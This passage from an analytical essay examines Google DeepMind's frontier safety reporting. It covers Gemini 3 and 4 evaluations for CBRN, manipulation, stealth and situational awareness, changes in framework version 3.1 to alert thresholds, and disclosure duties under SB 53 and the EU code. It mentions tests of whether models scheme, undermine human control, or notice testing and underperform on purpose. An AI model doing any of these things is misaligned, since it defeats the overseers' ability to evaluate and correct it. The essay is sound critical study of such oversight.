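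As with the cyber verdicts on Gemini 2.5, the evidence in the CBRN verdicts grew stronger but the conclusion stayed the same. In November, Google called the model's information "occasionally actionable". In February it dropped "occasionally" but ruled out the CCL because the instructions were still not novel, complete or detailed enough for the critical stages of an attack. This may well be right, since an attacker who gets stuck at one critical stage fails. Google did not explain how complete the instructions would have to be, or why the model remained below the alert threshold despite the change in description.

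To test Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, Google ran an online study with 610 volunteers. Some talked to a model that Google had instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. Google then compared how much the two groups' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The model's highest odds ratio, 3.6, means that the odds of a change in belief were 3.6 times as high with the model as with the flashcards. Without the alert threshold, readers cannot tell how close that result came to triggering an alert.

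The situational awareness results matter for Google's argument that its models cannot scheme successfully. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google still judged the model to be below the alert threshold, because its results on other challenges were uneven and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. Under Google's safety case, weak stealth alone would be enough to support that verdict, but the argument now depends mostly on stealth tests that the outside reviewers had judged uneven.

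In the February card, Google also went back from "unlikely" to its original "we can assume" when it described what the safety buffer guarantees for later models, despite its experience with Deep Think.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the recalibrated CBRN warning in the November report and the late results for the upgraded Deep Think in February. Rohin Shah has given the fullest answer so far to the wider complaint that outsiders cannot check Google's reasoning. He said such reports are not mainly meant to let people check the work. That describes the February card better than the November report, which explained enough of Google's cyber method for an outsider to dispute it.

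### Version 3.1 of the framework

Two months after the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the framework. The two version numbers are unrelated. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary, lists tracked capability levels and a higher security standard for misuse risks as the two main changes.

A tracked capability level marks a danger that is significant but not severe, below a CCL. Google set one for CBRN and one for stealth and situational awareness. Models that reach either level need a proportionate assessment and safeguards. The stealth and situational awareness level is almost word for word the old first level of instrumental reasoning, at which Google cannot rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control. Google called that a critical level in version 2.0 and an illustration in version 3.0. It now ranks lower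 than it did in 2025, but it has a procedure that includes periodic risk assessments covering Google's internal use of the model. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so this level has none.

The new security standard, level 2+, is RAND level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google now recommends it for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs. It partly addresses Stein-Perlman's objection that criminals could steal the weights of current models, though he had asked for level 3.

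Google also loosened its description of alert thresholds. In version 3.1, thresholds in every domain may draw on test results, expert assessments and "other sources of information", a freedom that version 3.0 had given Google only for AI research. If a model crosses a threshold but Google judges it still distant from the CCL and its risks acceptable, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". Earlier versions let Google adjust a threshold when progress was too fast for the safety buffer, and the new clause also lets it do so when a model triggers the threshold too early.

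It makes sense to reset an alert threshold that triggers too early, because staff who receive constant false alerts will start to ignore them. But the clause also lets Google decide that a test was too easy after a model has scored highly on it, without announcing the decision, which is why unstated thresholds are suspect.

Google also changed its definition of release. It must now assess a new frontier model before first deploying it externally, except for "low-risk" releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if a governance body accepts the remaining risk. Axios reported in July 2026 that Google treated restricted releases in its biosecurity work as low-risk in this sense. The exception would not have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when Google gave it to all its free users.

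Google DeepMind says on its framework page that its safety reports give "the full results" of its evaluations and its model cards summarize them. In July 2026 the page listed one such report, for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3.1 Pro results appeared only in the model card's summary table.

### Gemini 4

Google's next report was far longer. On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), by Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced the model as "rolling out soon". Google's post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October, and Google dated the full report to the same month. Although the announcement came about two weeks before the safety post, Google had yet to roll out the model, unlike the one it opened to the public in March 2025.

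Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. Twelve pages cover CBRN risk, compared with about three in the May 2025 card, and separate sections cover outside testing for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation. The report also covers whether the model noticed it was being tested and underperformed on purpose.

The Argon report covers two subjects that the Gemini 2.5 documents barely addressed. The first is the strength of Google's safeguards, which takes up eight pages and includes tests of how well the safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm withstand jailbreaks. The second is the effect of AI on Google's own research. Instead of relying on RE-Bench alone, Google now makes what it calls a holistic assessment. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI is automating some components of the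 work while people remain involved. These findings address the CCL much more directly than a benchmark score does, because the CCL is defined by a real acceleration of progress.

Google soon followed Argon with Carbon. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. How much of the Argon assessment can carry over to Carbon depends on how version 3.1 of the framework defines a model. Google treats two versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same training run, and a later version needs a new full assessment only if its gains could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google's models have been above the alert threshold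 for cyberattack since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so gains in that domain are the most likely to matter.

### What the law requires

Google's reporting is no longer purely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

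The Act would have settled much of the spring 2025 dispute, because it counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to others for use, whatever the release is called. It exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but that would hardly cover a release to hundreds of millions of people. Publishing the results five weeks after release would now probably break the law.

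The Act requires less disclosure about thresholds than the critics want. A developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Google can plausibly meet this requirement by publishing its CCLs and explaining its early warning tests. The Act does not expressly require developers to publish the score that triggers an alert, and it allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or cybersecurity, as long as companies describe and justify them.

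The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator. Its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, the day after Google launched Deep Think. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which Google has signed. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and justify them. They must report on each model to the European AI Office by the time they place it on the market. They have to publish only summaries of their safety framework and model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developers' safeguards.

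The code therefore comes closer to what Google's critics wanted, since a company has to state where a risk tier begins for a regulator to measure it. But that statement goes to the AI Office and may not be made public. METR (2025), the organisation behind RE-Bench, has published a template for company frameworks that includes a section on risk tiers and draws mainly on the code, but also on SB 53. METR cautions that it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.
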